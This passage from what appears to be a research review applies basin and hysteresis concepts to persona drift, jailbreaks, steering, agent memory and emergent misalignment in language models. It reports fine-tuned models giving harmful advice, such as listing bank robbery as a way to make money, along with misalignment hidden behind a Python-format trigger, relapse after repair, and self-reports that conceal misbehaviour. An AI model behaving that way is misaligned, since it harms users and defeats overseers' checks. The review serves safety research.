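These experiments are good evidence of a restoring tendency in one model, but the tendency is weak, since the model restored the answer in about one trial in 26. The experiments tested steering towards off-topic concepts, and McKenzie and colleagues leave steering towards harmful or dishonest behaviour to future work. An answer about body positions is plainly wrong for a question about probability, so the mistake is visible in the text. A harmful answer to a harmful request is on topic and would lack that cue.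 Resistance could also work against a developer, because the model cannot distinguish safety steering from an attack.

### Does drift settle at a level?

If something pulls a model back, drift should stop at some level instead of growing throughout a conversation. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it does, and that reminders lower the level. They measured drift by comparing the probabilities that two models assign to the possible next tokens:

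D = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

Here q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to token y, and p(y) is the probability from GPT-4.1, which served as the example of a model that keeps to its goal. D is zero when the two agree completely. Their recurrence model describes how D changes from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

The function g is the systematic tendency to drift or return, η is bounded noise, and δ is the effect of a reminder. The equilibrium, D*, is the level at which the average change is zero.

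One of their experiments was an eight-turn writing task. The model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. Each later turn brought an instruction that conflicted with these rules, such as a request for a personal anecdote. In some runs, Dongre and colleagues restated the rules at turns 3 and 6. They then fitted a straight line to the changes,

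D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t)

and estimated the equilibrium as −a/b. They took a negative b as evidence of a restoring force, because it means that D tends to fall after it has been high.

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Estimated equilibrium | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, against itself | No | −0.96 | 1.8 | 49% |
| GPT-4.1, against itself | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 | 49% |
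| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 | 54% |

The result they emphasise is Llama 8B's fall from 20.4 to 17.6. The 70B model's estimated equilibrium rose slightly with reminders.

A negative slope does not establish a restoring force, because random noise produces one too. Suppose that D(t) = μ + e(t), where μ is a fixed average and e(t) is noise with variance σ², drawn afresh at each turn. The change from one turn to the next is then e(t+1) − e(t). Its covariance with D(t) is −σ², and the variance of D(t) is σ², so the fitted slope is

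b = −σ²/σ² = −1

After an unusually high value, the next one will probably be lower, whatever the model is doing. The intercept is μ, so the estimated "equilibrium" is just the average. The line should also explain half of the variance in the changes, σ² out of 2σ². Four of the six published slopes are within 0.25 of −1, and two of the lines explain 49% of the variance.

In this example, D varies only because replies vary. Nothing has displaced the model, so D's return to the average within one turn is not evidence of a strong restoring force. To find a restoring force, an experimenter has to displace the model on purpose and measure how quickly it returns.

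The slope of −2.44 causes a different problem. In the fitted line, each turn multiplies the distance from D* by 1 + b, or −1.44. D would cross 17.6 at every turn and land 44% farther away each time, so it would not settle there. The slope more likely results from too little data. Eight turns give only seven changes, and the paper's rank correlations are all values that seven points can produce.

A second experiment gives better evidence that reminders help. The models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and received reminders of it at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 6% to 12%. A judge's ratings of how well the models kept to the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. For most models, divergence dropped immediately after a reminder, but in some cases drift then resumed. We'd expect drift to resume if a reminder pushes the model back briefly without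 changing where it settles.

### Reminders that vanish after one reply

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) came closer to a withdrawal test in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* by deleting each reminder once the model had replied to it. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, even though the description of the student stayed in the system prompt throughout.

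Some reminders repeated the full description, and others only told the model to remember it. In a third version, a separate monitor model wrote an instruction about the symptoms that had faded or become too strong. Reminders came either on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24, or on an adaptive one, whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value.

| Reminder | Timing | Reduction in the rate of decline | Final score |
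|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.6 |
| "Remember your persona" | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| "Remember your persona" | Adaptive | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full description | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full description | Adaptive | 38% | 12.9 |
| Specific instruction | Adaptive | 87% | 18.9 |

Every kind of reminder slowed the drift but none stopped it. The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. Adaptive timing had no overall advantage, although it usually led to more reminders when the content was the same. The 87% figure is hard to interpret because the monitor was correcting the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. The monitor also saw the recent conversation and the ratings, so we can't tell which of these made the difference.

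Under the fixed schedule, nearly all of the decline in the average score happened during four-turn intervals without a reminder. With the short reminder, the average score fell by 0.55 in intervals that began with a reminder and by 4.77 in those that didn't. With the full description as the reminder, it rose by 0.82 and fell by 5.19, respectively.

This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the intervals without a reminder include the first one, when scores fell steeply in every group. In the group that never had reminders, scores seem to have fallen about 8 points in the first interval. If the other groups lost as much at the start, they lost 3 to 4 points in each later interval without a reminder, which is still more than the 2.4 points per interval in the group that never had reminders. The models seem to have lost part of the benefit soon after each reminder disappeared, although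 the replies they had written with the reminder present were still in the transcript.

These reminders pushed the models away from their usual character, whereas a safety reminder pushes them towards it. The symptoms may have faded because the models were returning to their usual character, or because the friend's later questions gave them fewer chances to show symptoms. If the models were returning to their usual character, the effect of a safety reminder might last longer.

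Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, offer some evidence that safety steering lasts after it is withdrawn. They copied the context at various points in long sessions between people and AI coding agents, then asked an unrelated question in each copy, such as the model's favourite programming language. A model that might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat might pick Python after a coding session. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much the reply sounded like the usual assistant, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after a real session than after filler text of the same length.

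They then inserted a short exchange, called an anchor, before the question. One user message reminded the model of its identity, another showed the format of a suitable answer, and each was followed by a scripted acknowledgement. The anchor restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured, and they detected no decay in this effect over the conversation lengths they tested.

The anchor's effect lasted much longer than that of the reminders in the ADHD study, but the anchor also stayed in the context, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of direction. Placebo exchanges suggested that the anchor worked partly by interrupting the session, regardless of what it said about identity. If almost any brief, ordinary exchange can restore the assistant's manner, that would fit the idea of an assistant basin, but it would also fit the simpler idea that a model's manner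 follows the most recent text in its context. Deleting the anchor after a few turns, while keeping the replies that followed it, would help to distinguish these explanations.

### One edit to the cache

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edit the model only once per answer. After the model has read the prompt, they change the cached keys, K, and values, V, of a single token near its end:

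K* = K + c(k)·S(k)

V* = V + c(v)·S(v)

The method applies the vectors S(k) and S(v) at every layer, with strengths set by the coefficients c(k) and c(v), and then the model writes its answer normally. Each vector is the average difference between the cached entries after prompts whose worked examples show their reasoning and the cached entries after prompts whose examples give only the answers.

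The edit affected whole answers. Llama 3.2 1B's answers grew from an average of 122 tokens to 291 because the model explained more of its reasoning. Other vectors represented particular styles. In a test on 20 questions, SmolLM2 360M, a very small model, was given the vector for each style. It numbered its steps in 95% of answers and argued by analogy in 90%, but used a rarer style, with premises in square brackets, in only 15%.

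One edit to the cache can affect hundreds of later tokens, but this doesn't show that the model has moved into a new basin, because the edit is still in place. The altered entries stay in the cache, and every later token can attend to them, much as it can attend to an instruction in the prompt. The first words of the answer also help sustain the effect, because a model that has written "Step 1" will probably write "Step 2" next. Restoring the original entries after the first sentence would show how much those words contribute. Belitsky and colleagues tested single answers on reasoning tasks, so their results don't show whether the effect of a safety edit would last through several turns of pressure from a user.

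*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* has a clearer example of an edit whose effects build on each other. The researchers trained a 7B Qwen model to follow a series of moves in two abstract puzzles and write down the state after each move. They then altered the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The next state the model wrote followed from the altered value 80% of the time in one puzzle and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind.

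When the model wrote all the states itself, the effect continued. In the second puzzle, each of the next three states matched the altered course about 86% of the time, though the effect was weaker in the first puzzle. The model based each state on the one it had just written, so the edit's effects carried forward through the text. A persona could persist in the same way if each reply depended strongly on the one before. But the researchers had trained this model to compute each state from the last, and ordinary conversation has no such strict rule.

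A developer might instead save a steering vector and reuse it in another conversation. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) does this with statements about users. The model first reads a statement such as "I can't stand jazz music", and the software stores the average change this causes in the model's activations. In a later conversation without that statement, the software adds the change back whenever the subject seems to match. The model is therefore steered again each time, rather than still being affected by the first push.

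On unrelated questions, where the software rarely added a vector, about 98% of replies were token-for-token identical to those of a model with no memory. When the software did add one, it improved replies less than putting the original statement in the context did. Jumle scored replies from −1 to 1 by whether their recommendations suited the user. At moderate strength, vectors for broad leanings such as vegetarianism raised this score by 0.20 in a 2B Qwen model and 0.11 in a 9B one, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 when the statement was in the context. At twice that strength, 61% of the 2B model's replies and 41% of the 9B model's were incoherent.

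Facts did worse. The models used them properly in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96% to 98% when the fact was in the context. When Jumle asked for the name of the user's dog, one model replied "I Pepper Pepper Pepper" and kept repeating the name. Jumle's explanation is that a stored vector is a fixed average and can't adapt to the question, while attention recomputes what a sentence implies for each new question. Refusing well also depends on the question, so a stored vector might handle it badly too.

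A vector meant to make a model dislike something could make the model recommend it. When Jumle made the vector by subtracting the activations for the opposite statement ("I'm a huge jazz fan"), the models advised users against whatever the vector targeted. When Jumle subtracted only the activations without any statement, the vector mostly captured the subject and lost the dislike, and the models recommended jazz. A vector intended to keep a model away from a dangerous subject could conceivably push it towards that subject, though Jumle tested only everyday tastes, habits and facts.

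## Does any change outlast the conversation?

Opening a new chat ends any persona or jailbreak that existed only in the old one. The weights have not changed and the new context contains none of the old text, so the model starts from its default, however far the last conversation had moved it. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, gives this statelessness as one reason developers began adding memory to AI agents.

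This reset doesn't show that the old change was only temporary. In the double well, it is like picking up the ball and putting it back at −1, which works whichever valley the ball was in. Reopening the old chat would restore the transcript, and probably the persona with it. A change reaches a new chat mainly when software saves some text and gives it to the model later, or when somebody trains the weights further.

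### What a saved note carries over

Personal agents, AI systems that do tasks for one user over many chats, often write notes for later use. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a claim a user makes in one chat affects answers in the next. They gave sixteen models 1,600 tasks each, in two agent frameworks. After a five-turn first chat, they wiped the conversation history and the cache, then opened a new chat with three neutral questions. Only notes the agent had chosen to write could carry over.

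In one task, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and asked for a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent noted that the user preferred this method. In a new chat, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client and didn't mention the method, but the agent still told the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

The agent's later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where it had saved the claim, compared with 35.6% where it had not. The second figure is well above zero because a model can side with a claim it has never seen. The comparison isn't randomised, so agents may tend to save claims they would have sided with anyway, which would exaggerate the effect of the note.

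A further test on one model, MiniMax-M3, makes it less likely that the saved claims were unusually persuasive in themselves. A strong instruction against saving reduced reliance on the claim to the level of runs that had saved nothing. If the claims themselves had been unusually persuasive, reliance should have stayed higher.

Editing the saved note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, but it reduced MiniMax-M3's reliance on the claim only from 36.3% to 30.3% in one framework and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other. The model saved the claim in only about 23% of runs, however. If a note adds about 32 points, as it does on average across models, notes account for 7 or 8 points of the total, and editing them removed about 6.

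Notes can also affect what an agent does. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of user traits that were irrelevant to the task, such as impatience or concern about cost. The models chose worse settings for software tools at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. This difference shows that the content of the memories matters, not just the presence of stored text. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports a similar rise in sycophancy, with an average failure rate of 19.3% without memory and about 37.5% to 44.9% with it.

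The software applies a saved note again in each new session, so the change it causes depends on that repeated push. The change could become self-sustaining if an agent kept rewriting its notes in stronger terms. In 38.8% of Mao and colleagues' runs, the agent wrote the claim down with more authority than the user had given it. But they ran only one follow-up chat per task, so we can't tell whether the wording would keep getting stronger. They also tested particular claims rather than whole personas, which might carry over more or less easily.

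### When training changes the landscape

The other route is further training, which can cause harm well beyond the subject trained on, as in emergent misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, it listed robbing a bank first. Training on correct answers did not cause this broad misalignment.

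The team then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after training. One of its 2.1 million features, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

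*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Training on bad data strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to the assistant's identity. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of the important features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

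These results suggest that different datasets lead to similar internal changes. However, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute how general this similarity is. For each fine-tuned model, they extracted an average direction in the activations associated with misalignment, then compared these directions by cosine similarity (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation).

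| Base model | Training data compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

Rewriting the same advice as code nearly halved the similarity (last row), which suggests that some of the convergence comes from a shared format. There is also evidence against one common direction. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised them to 15.28%. OpenAI's toxic persona feature could still be common to all these datasets, since two directions can share a component and otherwise differ.

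Li and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from the training data, as measured in the original model's activations (an average rank correlation of −0.73). Models that were only told to be evil in a system prompt showed no such consistent pattern. Fine-tuning therefore seems to change the landscape more near the training data than far from it, instead of putting the model into an evil persona everywhere.

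### How consistent is the misaligned persona?

If fine-tuning produced a single harmful character, the model's description of itself should match its behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six datasets. They asked each version 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that got at least one harmful answer. They also showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled.

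| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |

The same split appeared when the models had to pick out their own answers from pairs. The financial model picked out 99% of its very harmful answers. The insecure-code model picked out only 14% of its very harmful answers but 97% of its harmless ones. Early tests on Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split. A developer who checked for misalignment by asking the model about itself would therefore miss half of these cases, including the one with the most harmful behaviour.

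*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that harmful fine-tuning erodes a model's ability to keep personas apart. When models trained on harmful data answered questionnaires in character, their answers varied more between repetitions and were more often extreme. In Qwen3 235B, the internal differences between personas also fell along fewer dimensions. This erosion could happen alongside a shift towards a harmful persona, but we wouldn't expect answers to vary more between repetitions if the model had settled into a deep new basin.

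### Is broad misalignment easier to learn than narrow?

A model trained on bad medical advice often learns something broader, even though it could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. To ask why, we need a second landscape, in which position represents the model's weights and height represents the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training answers. Training moves the weights downhill. A solution is stable in this landscape if further small changes to the weights don't easily spoil it, which is different from a persona being stable within a conversation.

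Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that Soligo and colleagues had found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, based on measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrower solution by training Qwen 2.5 32B on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps. Some schedules repeatedly raised the step size after lowering it, which can move the weights from one low point to another.

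They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the financial advice better but was less misaligned on other subjects. Any apparent advantage shrank as they used more test questions, so they found no convincing narrow solution. This fits the idea that the broad solution is easier to reach. But they tried only one model and one dataset, and they acknowledge that all the runs may have ended at the same low point. A narrow solution could exist that none of these schedules reached.

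OpenAI's experiments with reinforcement learning add indirect support. Here the model writes its own answers and receives only a score, which carries much less information than a bad answer to copy. Rewarding wrong answers in one subject still made reasoning models broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may draw on a representation of misbehaviour that the model already has.

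### Repair and relapse

The broad solution may be easy to reach, but a little further training also seemed enough to undo it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes retraining the GPT-4o version that had learned to write insecure code. Its measured misalignment returned to 0% after 30 training steps on secure code, a total of 120 examples. The accompanying paper gives 200 examples for complete suppression. Both numbers are small compared with the 6,000 examples in the insecure-code dataset.

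Very fast repair can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. At first, 40 good examples seemed enough to repair the model, and it stayed aligned when they retrained it on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the very rapid repair largely disappeared, and the second round of bad advice made the repaired model misaligned again. OpenAI used different data, so its result may not have this problem, but the number of examples needed for a repair depends on more than their content.

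Showing that a repaired model can relapse is different from showing that it relapses more easily than a model that was never misaligned. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain why it might. They treat a model's answers as a mixture:

π = S·π⁺ + (1 − S)·π⁻

Here S is the probability of an aligned answer, π⁺ is the distribution of the model's aligned answers, and π⁻ is the distribution of its misaligned ones. Repair can restore S without restoring π⁻. In the simplest version of their theory, when the model trains on data with distribution p, the data push S up or down by an amount proportional to

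Σ (π⁺(y) − π⁻(y))·p(y)

Suppose the bad data consist of a single answer that an aligned reply would never contain. If that answer makes up 10% of an unchanged model's misaligned answers and 50% of a repaired model's, the sum is −0.1 for the unchanged model and −0.5 for the repaired one. The same data would then push the repaired model towards misalignment five times as hard, even if the two models had been misbehaving equally often.

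To test the prediction, Huang and colleagues trained three small models on bad advice for different lengths of time. They then trained each model on good advice until its misalignment was within 3 percentage points of its original level, and retrained it on the bad advice. The models relapsed faster when their first training on bad advice had lasted longer. This resembles a converted cell's memory of its origin, and even more closely resembles the primed HL-60 cells, which looked untreated but converted faster the second time.

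A trace of the bad training also seemed to remain after the repair. In Gemma 2 2B, after the longest period of bad training, each token of the bad advice was still about 20% more probable on average than in the original model, though in one of the three runs the trace was weaker after the longest period than after the shortest. The good advice used for the repair could have caused part of this increase by making the model more familiar with advice in general. The same familiarity could also explain some of the faster relapse. A useful control would be to replace the first period of bad advice with the same amount of good advice, then measure how quickly the model becomes misaligned.

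Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for a remaining trace of misalignment without retraining the model on bad data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard test questions. When they asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the insecure code used in training, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 0.41%, or roughly ten in 2,400. A GPT-4o that had never been fine-tuned gave none.

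Mixing the good and bad examples produced a much larger hidden effect than training on them in sequence. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% with the Python instruction. A model like this would seem like the ordinary assistant at the start of a new chat, but a harmless formatting request could bring out the misaligned behaviour.

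## How can basin stability and escape be measured in a model?

Whether a change seems to last within a conversation can depend on what the experimenter asks, when they ask it and what they compare the answers with. The tests that biologists use on reprogrammed cells suggest a procedure that settles these choices in advance:

1. Choose a measure of the behaviour.
2. Run the conversation undisturbed many times, to find how much the measure varies by itself.
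3. Apply an intervention of known strength for a known number of turns.
4. Withdraw it, but keep the replies the model wrote in the meantime.
5. Continue with neutral messages from the user.
6. Compare the results with copies of the conversation that ran for just as long without the intervention.

None of the studies described so far applied all six steps to a persona or a jailbreak, but together they include most of the tools needed to do so.

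### Choosing a measure

A model's description of itself can change at a different rate from its behaviour, so an experimenter who relies on self-reports can miss a behavioural change. *Stable Personas* (2026) compares self-reports with observers' ratings at turns 6, 12 and 18 of the same conversations. In 20 conversations with a Claude model, the average self-report rose only from 18.4 to 19.4 between turns 6 and 18, while the observers' rating more than doubled, from 2.07 to 4.48.

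The measure also has to distinguish a model that has lost a persona from one that can no longer answer properly. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to remove an impolite persona from Llama 3.1 8B. Two standard methods scored 73.7 and 75.0 out of 100 for forgetting the persona but about 1 out of 100 for answer quality, because the model had stopped writing usable text. A withdrawal test therefore also needs a separate quality score, so that a model that has broken down isn't counted as having returned to normal.

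The result also depends on how much text the measure covers. At the largest dose with the shorter memory, 16% of Kaplanski's runs stayed in their new group when the measure covered the last six or seven steps, and 27% did when it covered only the final output.

### Probes that leave no trace

Asking a model who it is changes the conversation, because the question and the answer both join the transcript. Luo and Laban avoided this in *SPASM* (2026), a system for generating conversations between two models. Before each turn, they made a separate call to the model with the same system prompt and history, and asked three fixed questions about its values, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. The answers never entered the conversation. Luo and Laban turned each answer into an embedding, E, and compared it with the answer from before the conversation began:

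Drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A(0)), E(A(t)))

Here A(t) is the answer at turn t. The score is 0 when the two embeddings point the same way and can go up to 2. It measures how far an answer has moved but not in which direction, so a model that has turned into an oracle could score the same as one that has turned into a blander assistant. Comparing the answers with examples of both characters would distinguish the two cases.

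An experimenter can also send a harmful request in a separate call, so that the model's refusal or compliance doesn't affect the rest of the main conversation. The call must have the same context as the main conversation at that point. Luo and Laban kept the persona's system prompt in their probes, which suited their purpose, but keeping it in probes sent after the prompt has been withdrawn would reapply the intervention.

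*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) uses side branches to test whether a sentence can limit a risk-related persona to decisions about risk or money. The dialogue branched at turns 1, 5 and 10 into eight questions, six of them about unrelated choices such as a ringtone. Between these turns, the model answered seven fixed shopping questions that mentioned no trait. The limit held throughout in only three of eight models. Four of the other five had already failed at turn 1, before any shopping questions, and GPT-5.5 began to fail later. Without the measurement at turn 1, all five failures would have looked like effects of the conversation.

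### The undisturbed range and the push

An experimenter can find the usual range by running the same conversation 100 times without the intervention and taking, for example, the middle 95% of scores at each turn. Each turn needs its own range because conversations drift even without the intervention. If drift levels off, as Dongre and colleagues argue, the range should eventually stop changing, which would be a good time to begin the intervention.

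The experimenter needs to be able to vary the intervention's strength and length separately. Strength might be the number of examples in a prompt or the size of a steering vector, and length is the number of turns. After withdrawing the intervention, the experimenter should check that it is actually gone, as Fraile Navarro did by recording what the software sent to the model.

The messages that follow are harder to choose, because no message is completely neutral. Lu and colleagues found that practical questions tend to pull a model towards the assistant, so a script of shopping questions could exaggerate recovery. The experimenter can run two scripts on separate copies, one with practical questions and one with open-ended remarks that give the persona room to continue. If the persona survives the practical questions, or disappears during the open-ended remarks, the script is unlikely to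 be the reason. Both scripts should be written before the experimenter sees any replies, so that the simulated user can't react to the model.

Fixing the cut-offs in advance also helps. Fraile Navarro wrote down the sample sizes, predictions and scoring rules before each batch of runs, and kept the predictions that turned out to be wrong.

### Copying a conversation

An experimenter can save a conversation at any turn and continue it 100 times from that point, which a biologist can't do with a colony of cells. The share of continuations that return to the usual range estimates r(x), the probability of return from the saved state x.

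Copying an agent that uses tools requires more than copying the text. According to *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), a full snapshot contains the conversation history, the states of the agent and its tools, the simulated user's context and the original random seed. If the agent deletes a file after the snapshot, for example, the file must be restored for each copy.

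An experimenter can test whether a snapshot copies the state accurately by restoring it and changing nothing. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports 16 such replays of a discussion between several agents, with random sampling turned off. Every later call and the final state were identical. The researchers also made small changes at points where the model's two most likely next tokens were almost tied. The text stayed different in all 15 of these continuations, but only three ended in a different decision, so a lasting difference in text is poor evidence that behaviour has changed.

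Copies taken at different points during a push can show when the push becomes unnecessary. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) does this for diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill in the words over several passes. It compares the chance of meeting a target when extra guidance stops partway with the chance when the guidance continues to the end. In a conversation, let P(L) be the share of copies that end in the persona after a push of L turns, and P(on) the share when the push never stops. The "commitment horizon" is the smallest L for which

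P(on) − P(L) ≤ ε

and for which the same holds at every longer L tested, where ε is a small loss that the experimenter is willing to ignore. The doxycycline experiments measured much the same thing in days. If no L qualifies, the persona depended on the push for the whole test.

### Return time, escape and dose

Return time is the number of turns a copy takes to get back to normal. A single reply can land in the usual range by luck, so a reasonable definition asks for three in a row:

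Return time = the smallest t for which the scores at t, t + 1 and t + 2 are all in the usual range

Some copies will not have returned when the experiment ends. Leaving them out would shorten the average return time, as it did with the students' jailbreaks, so it is better to record their times as "longer than T", where T is the last turn, and report the median.

Escape probability is the share of copies that are still outside the usual range at the end:

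P(escape) = copies outside the range at turn T / all copies

Net escape = P(escape) with the intervention − P(escape) without it

The last term is the stochastic floor for this measure. A high net escape may not be escape in the full sense, because the change may depend on text in the transcript.

The half-effect dose can mean either the dose at which half of all copies escape or the dose that produces half of the largest effect. A common curve for the latter is

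E(d) = E(max) · dʰ / (Dʰ + dʰ)

where E(d) is the net escape at dose d, E(max) is its ceiling, h sets the steepness and D is the half-effect dose. The two meanings can give very different answers. In Kaplanski's main experiment, net switching never exceeded about 32 percentage points, so no dose moved half of the runs beyond the floor. But a dose of about 50 tokens already produced half of the largest effect.

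### Basin stability

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed measuring how stable an attractor is by the share of random disturbances from which the system returns to it:

S = ∫ ρ(x) · r(x) dx

Here ρ(x) is the probability density of disturbances that leave the system in state x. In their version, r(x) is 1 if the system returns from x and 0 if it doesn't. They noted that a system with randomness would need a probabilistic version. For a language model, r(x) can be the probability of return, estimated from copies.

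To estimate S, an experimenter draws N disturbances at random, follows each until it is clear where the system settles, and divides the number of returns by N. The standard error is √(S(1 − S)/N), which is below 0.023 for 500 disturbances. Schultz, Menck and colleagues point out in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) that this error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so a language model's large state doesn't increase the number of disturbances needed for a given error.

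Basin stability depends on which disturbances the experimenter samples. In the double well, the basin stability of x = −1 is 0.5 if disturbances put x anywhere between −2 and 2 with equal probability, and 0.8 if the range is −2 to 0.5. Similarly, a basin stability of 0.9 for a chatbot would be hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used to measure it.

Continuing one pushed conversation 100 times estimates r(x) for a single disturbance, not S. Even a good estimate of S, such as 0.62, could mean either that the model has a 62% chance of returning from each disturbance, or that it always returns from 62% of them and never from the rest. Only the second case would look like basins with a clear boundary. Running ten copies of each disturbed conversation would distinguish the two. In the first case, most disturbances would give between five and eight returns out of ten, while in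 the second, each would give ten or none. Biologists had a similar problem in deciding whether only a few cells could convert or all of them could.

An average over random disturbances also poorly predicts how a model will respond to deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the easiest way out of the basin. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) proposes measuring the weakest disturbance that moves a system out of its basin. For example, a model could return to its usual behaviour after 95% of random prompts even if one well-chosen sentence is enough to move it out of its basin.

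The speed at which a system recovers from small pushes does not show how large its basin is or how close the boundary lies. Menck and colleagues give the example of a simple rainforest model in which tree cover, C, changes at the rate gC(1 − C) − kC while it is above a critical level. Below that level the trees stop regrowing and the forest dies. Suppose that drought raises the critical level from 0.2 to 0.5. The share of starting values between 0 and 1 from which the forest recovers falls from 0.8 to 0.5, but the forest still recovers from small losses at the same rate, g − k, so the slowing that often warns of a nearby boundary would not appear.

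van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems*, count only the returns that meet an extra condition, such as a time limit or staying out of some region. For a chatbot, the condition might be returning within ten turns, or without giving a harmful answer on the way. The constrained share can fall earlier than the plain one. In the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection, the share of direct returns shrank over a wide range of settings in which ordinary basin stability did not change, and only then did the basins collapse.

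Schultz and colleagues also looked for systems in which the estimate fails. They simulated a driven pendulum with tangled basin boundaries and rounded the numbers more coarsely. This changed where some runs ended, but most of the estimated shares stayed within one standard error. In another system, where every region contains pieces of several basins, the shares changed by up to 50%. They suggest repeating the estimate at lower precision and comparing the difference with the sampling error. With a language model, the equivalent would be scoring the same conversations with a second judge or a slightly different cut-off.

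### Raising the pressure and lowering it again

To measure hysteresis, an experimenter raises the pressure in steps, waits at each step for the behaviour to settle, and then comes back down through the same steps. If m↑(p) is the measure at pressure p on the way up and m↓(p) is the measure on the way down, then

H(p) = m↓(p) − m↑(p)

and the hysteresis area is the sum of |H(p)| over the steps, each multiplied by the size of the step.

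Sweeping too quickly produces a gap even in a system with only one basin. Take the rule dx/dt = −x + u. If u rises by 0.1 per unit of time, x settles 0.1 below u. When u falls at the same rate, x settles 0.1 above it, so H is 0.2. At a tenth of the speed, H is 0.02. Repeating the sweep more slowly can therefore identify a gap that comes only from delay, because that gap will shrink.

The downward half of a sweep also comes later in the conversation, so the transcript is longer by then. At each step down, the fair comparison is with a copy of the model that has had as many turns but has never been under a higher pressure. Chang and colleagues made the equivalent comparison with HL-60 cells.

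The gap in *Reset Is Not Recovery* is in effect H at zero pressure. It is the probability of the user's wrong answer after the pressure and the reset, minus its probability in a clean conversation. The paper reports eight combinations of model and dataset in detail. The gap ranged from 0.037 to 0.659 in the seven where it was clearest, and was 0.011 in the eighth. Because it is measured only at zero pressure, it doesn't show the pressure at which the models would have changed back.

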